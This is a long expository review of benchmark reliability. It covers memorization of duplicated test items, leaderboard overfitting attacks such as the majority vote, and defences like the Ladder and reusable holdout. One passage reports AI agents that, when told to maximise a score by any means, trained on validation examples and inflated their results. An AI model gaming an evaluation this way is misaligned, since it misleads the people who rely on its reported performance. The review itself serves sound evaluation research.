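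That number is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because about 99% of the short sentences in the reference answers were also in the training set. Even a flawless system would have produced mostly training sentences. The network's errors are better evidence, since it often added true facts about a person or place that the input had not mentioned. When Aharoni and Goldberg entered only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, it output that Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot. It had learned to recognize a name and output the facts it had stored about it. On a new split that put each fact in either the training set or the test set, but not both, the same kind of network scored below 7, while copying the long sentence unchanged would have scored 55.7.

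### Similar items may just be easier

Comparing scores across bands of similarity to the training data can't by itself show that a system memorized the data. The test items most similar to the training data may also be the most ordinary, and a system that had learned a sound general rule would do better on ordinary items too. To separate the two explanations, one can train the same system with and without the duplicates and see on which items the score changes.

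In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that learn from human ratings to judge image captions remember their test data. One of them, Pearl, trains on a collection that contains 68.4% of the samples in another collection's test set, nearly always with identical ratings. Its agreement with human raters on that test fell from 61.3 to 57.6 on a 100-point scale after retraining without the duplicates. Agreement fell by 6.4 points on the duplicated samples but by only 1.2 on samples with unfamiliar images. In a control run, the researchers removed the same amount of similar material but left the duplicates in, and Pearl kept its whole advantage on the duplicated samples. That advantage also grew with every pass through the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4. A general shortage of training data would not produce this pattern,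 and I find it hard to explain by anything except memory.

A second program, DENEB, gained less than one point from duplicates, although its training set contained half of the same test. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to two causes. The first is that Pearl's training set stores each duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, once per rating, while DENEB's stores it once. The second is the type of model. When they trained simpler models on Pearl's data, having seen the test samples raised a small neural network's score by 8.4 points and a linear model's by only 2.1. The seven hand-written rules in the smoking challenge are an extreme case because they cannot store patient records at all. An overlap percentage is therefore weak evidence of how much a system remembered, since it only measures how much the system could have remembered.

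### When a third of the test repeats and little changes

A recent audit supports the defenders. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether a problem in plain English has been translated correctly into formal logic. They had separated training and test problems by identifier, but when they compared the wording, they found that 298 of the 950 test rows (31.4%) repeated a training problem under a new identifier. The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one, was 0.982 on the repeated rows, 0.955 on the other 652 and 0.961 overall, so the repeats had added 0.006. The nearest learned rival from outside their own family of models trailed by more than 0.15, so the ranking did not change.

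The reply works because the lead was so large. A simpler variant of Singh and colleagues' own model scored 0.956, and the 0.005 gap between the two models is smaller than the inflation the researchers found. On a leaderboard where adjacent scores are often that close, having a third of the data repeated could easily decide the order.

Simple arithmetic also limits what repeats can do to a near-perfect score. Let $q$ be the share of test items with a twin in training and $S$ the overall accuracy. Even if the system gets every repeated item right, its accuracy on the new items must be at least

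$$A_{\text{new}} \ \ge\ \frac{S-q}{1-q}$$

With $S = 0.99$ and $q = 0.314$, the bound is 0.985. Partial overlap can raise a mediocre score a lot, as it did for BART, but a mediocre system can only get a near-perfect score if nearly the whole test is repeated. With $q = 0.9$ the bound falls to 0.90, and with $q = 0.99$ it is zero.

A system that scores exactly 1.0 got every new item right, however much the test and training data overlap, so the remaining uncertainty is about how many items were new. If three of the 11 records in a category have twins in training, only eight are informative, and the exact lower confidence limit falls from 0.72 to 0.63. If 60 of 63 records have twins, only three are informative, and the limit is 0.29. These limits assume that the audit found all the twins. A measure that misses templates or paraphrases will count too many items as new.

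### When remembering is part of the skill

Data also repeats in real work, as when people type the same questions into search engines or new biology papers discuss familiar genes. Of the 6,331 gene mentions in the BC2GM test set, 2,308 exactly match one in the training set. A curator looking for the genes in next month's papers will see many of them again, so remembering gene names is useful. Remembering whole sentences is much less useful, because nobody needs a system to process the same abstract twice. BERT seems to have benefited more from familiar sentences than from familiar names. Its recall rose from 81% on the least similar sentences to 91% on those in the 0.50 to 0.75 similarity band, but only from 84.5% on the least familiar names to 87.8% on the most familiar.

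Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, goes further and argues that the best possible learner has to memorise. The argument starts from a definition. A learning method memorises the label of a training example to the degree that

$$\Pr[\text{correct on it when trained with it}]-\Pr[\text{correct on it when trained without it}]$$

is large. A typical example scores near zero, because the others already determine its label. A rare one, such as the only photograph of an unusual bird, scores high.

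Now suppose that the data consist of many small groups, and that a learner can't predict a group's label before it has seen a member. In a training set of $n$ examples, some groups will appear exactly once. A few of these are so rare that they will never matter again. Others each make up about one in $n$ of all cases, and there are enough of them to matter a good deal together. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so its best policy is to memorise both. Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not doing so, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their group. With ten labels, the best achievable error rate is around 15%, and a learner that doesn't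 fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea by training thousands of networks on random portions of image datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images whose accuracy depended noticeably on a single training image, usually one that looked similar.

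These results are good evidence that memorising can help on new images, but they don't show that a suspiciously high benchmark score reflects skill. A training image that helps with one similar test image could represent a rare kind of object that users will meet again, or it could be a near-copy of the test image that a random split happened to put in the training set. The benefit to the score looks the same in both cases. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising hurts when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's mathematical results extend to more typical datasets.

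Feldman defends storing a rare case as a way to recognise the next member of its group. A shared-task score counts this the same as recognising the stored case again. Whether repeats should count depends on how often cases recur in use. In the Natural Questions table, T5-11B is the best system on repeated questions and FID is far ahead on new ones. A help desk that gets the same hundred questions every week might reasonably choose T5-11B, even though FID beat it by 15 points on the full benchmark.

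## The view that repeated submissions fit the test set

A system's test score can overstate its skill even if its developers have never seen the items, because scores reveal information about the hidden answers. If two submissions differ in a single yes/no answer and the later one scores higher, the developer learns the correct answer to that item. Ordinary tuning also uses this information, though less precisely, whenever a developer keeps the best-scoring variant and builds the next ones on it.

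### How many systems one test set can rank

The usual guarantee covers systems that their developers finished before seeing any test score. If $k$ such systems take a test of $n$ independently drawn items, then

$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Blum and Hardt (2015) start from this bound in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions. The number of test items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of systems. To be 95% sure that every score is within 5 points of the truth, an organiser needs about 740 items for one system, 1,940 for 400 systems and 2,860 for 40,000.

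The proof assumes that the systems are fixed and the test items are drawn at random. Once a developer chooses a system based on earlier scores, even without cheating, the system also depends on which items were drawn, and the calculation no longer applies.

The number of items needed then depends on what the organisers report. If they return every exact score, the test has to grow roughly in proportion to $k$, as the construction below shows. If they add carefully chosen noise to the scores, it only has to grow with the square root of $k$. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), that growth rate is close to the best any computationally efficient method can achieve if developers may ask arbitrary questions about the data. Going from 400 systems to 40,000 therefore multiplies the test size needed by about 1.5 for systems fixed in advance, by 10 with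 carefully chosen noise and by roughly 100 with exact scores.

### A high score from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt show how bad things can get with a developer who knows nothing about the task. Every item has a yes/no answer, and the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in an answer sheet by tossing a coin for every item, submit it and note the score. Do this $k$ times.
2. Keep the sheets that got at least half the items right and throw away the rest.
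3. For each item, give the answer that most of the kept sheets give, and submit the result.

A sheet with 46 of 100 items right has 54 right once the developer reverses every answer, so discarding it wastes information. The calculation here uses the stronger variant, which keeps the bad sheets and reverses them.

On a test of 100 two-choice items, a random answer sheet gets 50 right on average, and its score is typically about four away from 50. Flipping every answer on the sheets that score below 50 raises the average to 54, so each sheet has a 54% chance of being right on a given item. If 400 sheets vote on each item, the right answer gets 216 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It loses only if its total falls 1.6 standard deviations below that average, which happens about 6% of the time. The final submission, made up of the winning answers, therefore scores about 94%, even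 though the developer's true skill is still 50%.

On 10,000 items the typical sheet is only 0.4 percentage points away from half. The right answer then gets 201.6 votes out of 400, and the final score is about 56%. In general the score is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the leaderboard score for a developer with no skill.

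| Test items | 100 submissions | 400 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 69% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 56% | 60% |

(With the discarding rule that Blum and Hardt published, 400 submissions reach about 87% on 100 items and 54.5% on 10,000.)

The majority vote's score depends only on the ratio of submissions to items, and reaching 99% takes between eight and nine submissions per item. A developer who gets exact scores can get there faster by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all the answers on a 100-item test in about 100 submissions. Rounding the scores largely blocks this method but hardly affects the majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that, with $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the vote's gain still grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when every reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$,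 which is 10 percentage points on a 100-item test. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, which made no difference.

The majority vote also resembles normal practice. Competitors often combine several of their systems by voting, and it is natural to pick the ones that did well on the leaderboard. Their systems have some real skill, which makes the contribution from luck harder to notice.

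### Submission limits and a second test set

A cap on submissions is the simplest defence. With a limit of three, a team that guessed at random and combined its answers by vote would score only about 56% on 100 yes/no items. But Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) object in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* that a strict cap also stops honest teams from improving their systems, which is the purpose of a competition.

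The organisers can also keep a second set of answers for the final ranking. In a Kaggle contest on photo quality that Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items, and the final ranking used another 8,400. The majority vote gains nothing on those 8,400 items, because no score the developer saw depended on their answers. This protects the prize but leaves the public leaderboard as unreliable as before. It also leaves fewer items for each ranking. The same split would have divided the 104 smoking records into about 31 for the leaderboard and 73 for the final ranking, and the leaderboard would probably have had only one record with the vague label "smoker". The final set also protects only the first ranking made with it. If later researchers tune their systems on those items, the same problem returns.

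### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to keep using one hidden set. The developer may do anything with the training data but can reach the hidden set, or holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. For each system the program

1. calculates the average score on the training set and on the holdout;
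2. returns the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, to which it adds a little random noise;
3. otherwise returns the holdout score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

A developer whose systems generalise well thus learns almost nothing about the holdout, only that the training score can be trusted. The method draws on differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that barely depend on any single record. The number of queries the method can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them involve overfitted systems.

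The proven guarantee requires far more data than a shared task has. With the constants in the proof, answering 400 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires at least about 800,000 holdout items, even if the budget allows for only one overfitted system. An organiser can run the program on less data, but the guarantee then no longer applies. The program also needs each system's training score, and teams in shared tasks usually submit only their outputs for the test items.

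### The Ladder

For leaderboards, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recommends Blum and Hardt's Ladder as more accurate than the general tool. The Ladder relies on the fact that a leaderboard needs a correct score only for the best submission so far. It compares each new submission's error rate with the lowest one reported so far. If the new rate is lower by at least a set margin $\eta$, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, it reports the previous lowest rate again.

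This works because there are few possible histories. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so with a margin of 0.05 the leaderboard can change only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. All the information that the developer receives consists of when those changes happened and how large they were. The organiser can list every system that a developer could possibly have built in response and apply the bound for fixed systems to the whole list. The error of the leaderboard is then at most of the order of

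$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

and the number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on test size from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

The bound is of little use for small tests. With 400 submissions and 10,000 items, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees a leaderboard accurate to within about 16 points, and with 100 items it guarantees nothing. The Ladder did much better in their experiments. On 4,000 labels, it withstood a version of the majority vote they had adapted to attack it. When they rescored 1,785 of the photo contest's submissions with it, only a few of the top ten changed places.

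A stricter version tells the developer only whether a submission beat the record. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried it in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* on AI agents that design and train models by themselves. On held-out data from all eight of their datasets, agents that received this single bit per submission matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, scores on reused and held-out items differed by at most 1.9 points, but each task had at least 5,000 reused items. For 50 submissions and seven new records, the basic form of their guarantee allows a gap of 4.7 points with 5,000 items and 33 points with 100.

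### Small samples defeat the Ladder

Chaibub Neto and colleagues organise biomedical competitions, where data is often scarce, and they found an attack that the Ladder fails to stop when the sample is small. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features each and shuffled the values to be predicted, so that no feature had real predictive value. Leaderboard scores were based on about 40 of the cases.

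The attacker submits 1,000 models with one feature each. The Ladder hides most of the scores, but the last change in the record reveals a feature that happens to fit the leaderboard cases. The attacker keeps this feature, submits 999 models that combine it with each of the others, and again looks for the last change. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model had an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard. Its expected error on new cases was about 1, no better than predicting the average for everyone.

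Chance patterns are stronger in small samples. The best of 1,000 independent, useless features will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the right answers in 40 cases, but only about 0.05 in 4,000. Such a feature clears the Ladder's margin, and the leaderboard data alone can't show that the improvement is due to chance.

Their remedy, LadderBoot, reports an average over random resamples of the leaderboard cases instead of the actual score. With ten resamples, the noise hid the changes from the attacker, but with 100 or 1,000 it did not. An attacker can still remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores, so they also recommend rejecting duplicates and keeping a cap on submissions. They suggest that an organiser who now allows three submissions might be able to allow 30 or 300. They acknowledge that the attacks are far more aggressive than what most competitors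 do.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also point out that the version of the Ladder meant for practical use doesn't suit F-scores. Its test for whether an improvement is clear works only for scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy, and F1 is not such an average. They replace the test with a resampling method that can handle other scores.

### Many ways to be the best

All these versions of the Ladder assume that there is a single record to beat. Many benchmarks report several scores, and their users disagree about which matter most. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models by their results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using every possible choice of four tasks. The 70 choices produced six different winners.

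Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out what this does to the Ladder's protection. In their model, a user may give each of $d$ criteria a weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the leaderboard has to report the lowest weighted error so far,

$$V_t(w) = \min_{s \le t} \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j R_j(f_s)$$

where $R_j(f_s)$ is the true error of submission $s$ on criterion $j$. Suppose three systems arrive in turn, with errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. With equal weights their errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second system sets a record and the third doesn't. But a user who cares only about the second task will find the third system the best by far. Each of the three is the best so far under some weighting, and the leaderboard has to reveal something about each of them.

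The longest possible run of such records, each by a fixed margin, grows exponentially with the number of criteria, $d$. If $d$ stays fixed, the necessary test size still grows only with $\log k$, though the constant rises steeply with $d$. Once $d$ reaches some multiple of $\log k$, each of the $k$ submissions can be a record for somebody, and the test size must again grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as it would if the leaderboard had to answer every question a developer could ask. This is true even if the leaderboard announces only the winner.

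Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, using Blum and Hardt's majority vote with two models in place of "yes" and "no". They chose two models that tend to fail on different questions and built thousands of "routers", each of which decides by coin toss which model answers each question. A final router sends each question to the model that most of the selected routers had chosen.

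They compared two kinds of leaderboard. A single-score leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. A multi-task leaderboard showed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. In each of 250 trials per benchmark, they randomly split the questions into a reused set, which supplied the leaderboard feedback, and a held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best score shown on the reused set and the best score on the held-out set. The table gives its 90th percentile in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that beats all the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

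| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Gap, several scores | Gap, single score | False winners, several scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
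| Average | | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place was false. The gaps include ordinary sampling error, which 204 questions would produce even without an attack, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback is more informative than either figure alone. The reason for the difference is clearest on HELM Lite, where the single-score leaderboard revealed almost nothing about the random routers because they hardly ever beat the real models' record, while the multi-task leaderboard revealed the scores of about 13,000 routers per trial.

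Even with a single score, false winners appeared in nearly half of all trials. That leaderboard had no margin, so any improvement counted as a record. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several. Larger margins reduce false winners further but also hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder, which records a submission only if it clearly improves the best result under some weighting. It comes close to the theoretical limit, but they leave open whether a simpler method could work with realistic amounts of data.

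### Are per-category F-scores feedback of this kind?

A results table with an F-score for each category reveals more than the multi-task leaderboard did, since it usually covers every submission, including those that are worse than an earlier one in every category. But the damage depends on how people use the table. If they only compare systems on one category at a time, the number of possible records grows in proportion to the number of categories. With five categories and a margin of 5 points, there can be at most 101 records, and the square-root penalty returns only when there are about as many categories as submissions. If people can weight the categories as they like, on the order of $\log k$ categories are enough to bring the penalty back.

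Researchers already reweight categories. Macro-F1 and weighted F1 are two weightings of the same F-scores, and dropping the vague "smoker" category, as some users of the smoking data did, amounts to giving it a weight of zero. For a task with 23 runs, $\log k$ is about 3, and the smoking challenge had five categories. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the theorem contains an unknown constant. Its proofs also assume scores that are averages over items, such as recall within a category. F1 is not such an average, though there is no obvious reason why it should be safer.

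Choosing variants of a system by their test scores can inflate the final score. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a system that finds five kinds of information in medical records, and the test set has 11 items of each kind. Every variant has a true recall of 0.9 for each kind, and their errors are independent. If the developer sees only overall recall and picks the best variant, its score will be about 0.96 on average. If the developer sees recall for each kind and combines the outputs of the best variant for each, the average score will be about 0.998. The combined system still has a true recall of 0.9, and building it took only ten submissions. Variants of one system usually share many of their errors, which would make the gain smaller.

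### How often developers do this

Allouah and Duchi show that benchmarks with several scores are vulnerable, but they leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. Ordinary developers don't submit 32,768 routers that choose at random. Finding out how often it happens would require tracing which comparisons guided which later models, then checking those models' gains on fresh data. Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary reuse might be harmless because developers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* supports this for single-score leaderboards, having found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Allouah and Duchi object that developers who follow several scores have many more chances to see a clear improvement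 that is only luck.

Researchers do have the opportunity to fit the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing a model's settings by its test score as common practice. It also suggests that the harm may stay small because models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so there are fewer lucky differences to select. Incentives also matter. Bertran and colleagues' agents showed no sign of overfitting when they saw only scores and had neutral instructions. When the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of those agents had trained on the examples, which is a cruder fault than using scores to guide changes.

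The number of submissions therefore helps in judging a near-perfect score. Each team in the smoking challenge had three entries, too few to raise a weak system's score to 1.0 on the 63 "unknown" records. The same score in a paper written today would be harder to judge, because the test answers now come with the download and papers seldom report how many variants their authors tried.

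## The view that high scores mostly reflect real skill

Some tasks are easy, and some that used to be hard no longer are. The best systems now misread about 13 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in MNIST's test set, an accuracy of 99.87%. Researchers have reused those images for decades, so adaptive overfitting ought to be worst there. But Yadav and Bottou observed no overfitting when they released a new set of MNIST test digits in 2019, as Mania, Miller and colleagues noted in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019).

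People who hold this view accept that an attacker can reach 94% by tossing coins, but they argue that ordinary developers don't behave like attackers. A good deal of data supports them.

### Public and final scores in 120 competitions

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Kaggle. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 of its classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. During a contest, contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set, but not on the private part that decides the final ranking. Both parts usually come from the same pool, so the difference between a submission's two scores estimates only adaptive overfitting.

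The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores were nearly equal. The TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge drew 24,263 submissions, though its public part had only 3,171 items. If a single attacker had sent that many random answer sheets to a test with 3,171 yes/no questions, the majority vote would have scored more than 98%. But the top tenth of submissions to the actual contest scored about a point higher on the private items than on the public ones.

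The evidence is consistent with some overfitting. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth did about a point worse on the private items. That test had nearly 200,000 items, so one point is about four standard errors, too large a gap to attribute to chance for a submission fixed in advance. The researchers also calculated how often randomly dividing each submission's mistakes would produce a gap as large as the real one. In the four busiest contests, improbably large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first entry. Overfitting would produce this order, though the calculation doesn't account for the similarity between many submissions. The defensible claim is that overfitting in these contests usually raised scores by a point or less.

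Across the accuracy contests, average gaps of up to two points were about equally common in both directions, but five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private items differed in kind. Another had about 4,000 test items, all brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public items, one had 209 private items and one had 100 private items.

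The researchers treat all five as outliers, which is fair for judging whether ordinary work on a large test set leads to overfitting, but for shared tasks the outliers are the relevant cases. The smoking challenge had 104 test records in total, and a score on a private part of 100 items has a standard error of up to five points even without overfitting. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't reduce this error, because the same 100 items decide every score. The size of the gap in such a contest is therefore weak evidence for or against overfitting. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

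The study is also limited as evidence about near-perfect F-scores because none of its five scoring rules was F1, and because comparing public and private scores can detect only adaptive overfitting. If a test item has a duplicate in the training set, that item is as likely to be in the private part of the test set as in the public part, so memorisation raises both scores and leaves no gap between them. Cues that give away the answer have the same effect.

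### Models that make the same mistakes

In theory, $k$ submissions can inflate a score on $n$ items by on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, far more than the inflation in Kaggle's contests. One explanation is that the contestants' systems were too similar for that much inflation. When a developer keeps the better-scoring of two systems, luck can affect the choice only through items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and similar systems have few such items.

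Mania and colleagues counted such items for 66 models built for ImageNet, with an average accuracy of about 76% on 50,000 photographs. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made their mistakes independently, they would be both right or both wrong on a share

$$(1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)+\mu_1\mu_2$$

of the photographs, which averages 0.62 over all pairs. The real average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

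This agreement means that more models can be evaluated on the same test set before their scores become unreliable. By the standard calculation, a test set of that size can be used to evaluate 257,397 models fixed in advance before the chance that at least one score is off by more than a point reaches 5%. Accounting for the agreement raises that number about fourfold. If one also assumes that every photograph is either easy for all models or hard in a way that makes their errors independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

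These numbers apply to models that their developers chose before seeing any scores. For developers who react to scores, the benefit depends on how much all the models they might have built would agree, which nobody can measure directly. Mania and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran a program that searches for good model designs by using the results of earlier ones. The designs it tried on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agreed on about 97.5% of items. The researchers leave open whether models are as similar outside image classification.

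Similarity between models also protects less against overfitting when the test is small. Two equally good models that differ on 15% of items will typically score about 0.2 points apart on 50,000 items, but about four points apart on 100. A developer who keeps the higher scorer on the small test is still choosing mostly by luck.

### Many possible answers

In a yes/no task, a developer who learns that an answer is wrong also learns the right one. If there are 1,000 possible labels, a wrong answer rules out only one of them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, worked out how much protection this gives. With $m$ classes, and leaving out logarithms and constants, $k$ submissions can raise the score of a developer who knows nothing about the task by at most

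$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

above guessing. While the first term is the larger, an attacker needs about $m/2$ times as many submissions as in a yes/no task for the same gain. Once $k$ exceeds $n/m$, the second term takes over and additional classes give no further protection.

Feldman and colleagues' efficient attack fell short of this limit, and they left open whether a better one existed. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) gives a better one. In its simplest form, the attacker makes a single submission that labels every item 1. If the score is at least $1/m$, the attacker keeps label 1 for everything, and otherwise switches to label 2. With more submissions, the attacker divides the items into groups and does much the same in each. Having many classes therefore slows an attacker down by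 the factor in the formula, but no more.

Real developers start with a good model, so Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet using a model that was right about 75% of the time. They used it to narrow each photograph to its few most likely labels, then tried to pick among those. Their best attack gained about three points with 5,000 submissions. The same number of coin-toss answer sheets would gain about 10 points on a test of 50,000 yes/no items.

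The official number of classes can overstate the protection against overfitting. Feldman and colleagues recommend counting only the hard-to-classify items as $n$ and only the labels that remain plausible for them as $m$. The smoking challenge had five categories, but a keyword search is enough to classify the 63 "unknown" records, and most of the difficulty lies in telling 11 current smokers from 11 past smokers. A developer tuning a system therefore faces something close to a two-label task with 22 items.

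### Models with short descriptions

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) think that neither explanation is enough. They object that Mania and colleagues' largest number depends on an assumption that is hard to verify, and that Feldman and colleagues' theorem concerns an artificial data distribution. They propose using the length of the shortest text that would let an expert rebuild the system to measure how much its developer could have learnt from the test set.

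There are at most $2^b$ texts of $b$ bits. If the list of systems they describe doesn't depend on the test set, the bound for fixed systems applies to the whole list, as it did for the Ladder. The logarithm in that bound is then proportional to $b$, so the error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{b/n}$, however many models the developers tried.

But descriptions rely on what the reader already knows. If a technique became popular because it did well on ImageNet, just naming it conveys information about ImageNet's test set. Arora and Zhang therefore imagine a reader who knew everything about the field when the test set was made and then fell asleep, like Rip van Winkle. The description can use older techniques by name but must explain every newer one in full. Describing batch normalisation, a later method for stabilising training, takes about 100 bits.

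In the full version of the bound, the true error rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is the solution of

$$p=\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\;\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(b+\log_2(C/\delta)\bigr)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the error rate on the test, $C$ is the longest description allowed (they use 5,000 bits) and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails (5%). They applied it to ResNet-152, an image model with an error rate of 4.49% on ImageNet, where an answer counts as an error only if the right label is not among the model's top five. They could describe the model in 426 bits, at one bit per character of English, which bounds its true error rate at 7.39%. This assumes that the sleeper already knew AlexNet, an earlier model developed on older data. Otherwise the description takes 729 bits and the bound is 8.49%. Even that error rate would still be respectable, although the whole field had spent years tuning its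 methods on the same photographs.

For a perfect score, $\hat L$ is zero and the equation has a simple solution:

$$p=\frac{a}{1+a},\qquad a=\frac{2\ln 2\,\bigl(b+\log_2(C/\delta)\bigr)}{n}$$

A system with a 426-bit description that made no mistakes on 50,000 items would have a true error rate of at most 1.2%. For a limit of 5%, it would need a perfect score on about 11,700 items. A system that nobody tuned on the test set needs only 72 items for roughly the same assurance. On a category of 63 items, the limit falls below 50% only if the whole description fits into about 28 characters, and on 11 items no description is short enough. A system with a perfect score on 11 items may still be good, but a short description is no evidence that it is.

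### Choosing settings on the test set

Theory and competition records leave some doubt about how much harm particular kinds of test-set reuse do, so *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured one kind directly. Every model has settings that its developer chooses before training, such as how fast it learns and which random numbers it starts from. Textbooks recommend choosing them on separate validation data. The study compared that practice with choosing them on the test set itself.

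They used eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. In each run, they split the data at random into training, validation and test sets, trained 30 models with random settings, and picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. They compared the two winners on the test set. With 30 runs for each design on each benchmark, they trained 36,000 models in total.

The benchmarks were MNIST-1D (short signals modelled on the MNIST digits), CIFAR-10, and three tasks about English sentences. A system decides whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC, whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. The table gives averages over the eight designs, in percentage points of accuracy. "Noise" is the run-to-run standard deviation of the honestly chosen model's score.

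| Benchmark | Test items (approx.) | Gain from choosing on the test set | Noise | Designs with gain below noise | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,000 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 | 48% | none |
| CoLA | 1,760 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 8 of 8 | 20% | one swap |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | 13% | one swap |
| MNIST-1D | 740 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 8 of 8 | 41% | none |
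| RTE | 510 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 7 of 8 | 26% | none |

Scores were inflated on every benchmark and for every design. The inflation was statistically significant in all 40 cases, but the significance test made that almost inevitable, because the model with the best test-set score can never score lower on that set than the model chosen on validation data. The size of the inflation is more informative. It was smaller than the noise in 20 of the 24 pairs of design and benchmark in the main experiments (CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC), and in 35 of 40 when RTE and CoLA are included. Relative to the noise, the inflation was largest on MRPC, although the highest single ratio, 1.25, was for DistilBERT on RTE.

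When there was no gain, it was nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings. The same settings tend to score best on both halves of the held-out data, and when they do, selecting by score can't exploit luck. A follow-up with 100 settings instead of 30, and with 10,000 test items, still showed no gain in 16 of 30 runs. Luck could matter more on the smaller sentence tasks, because their scores were noisier and the same settings were less often best on both halves.

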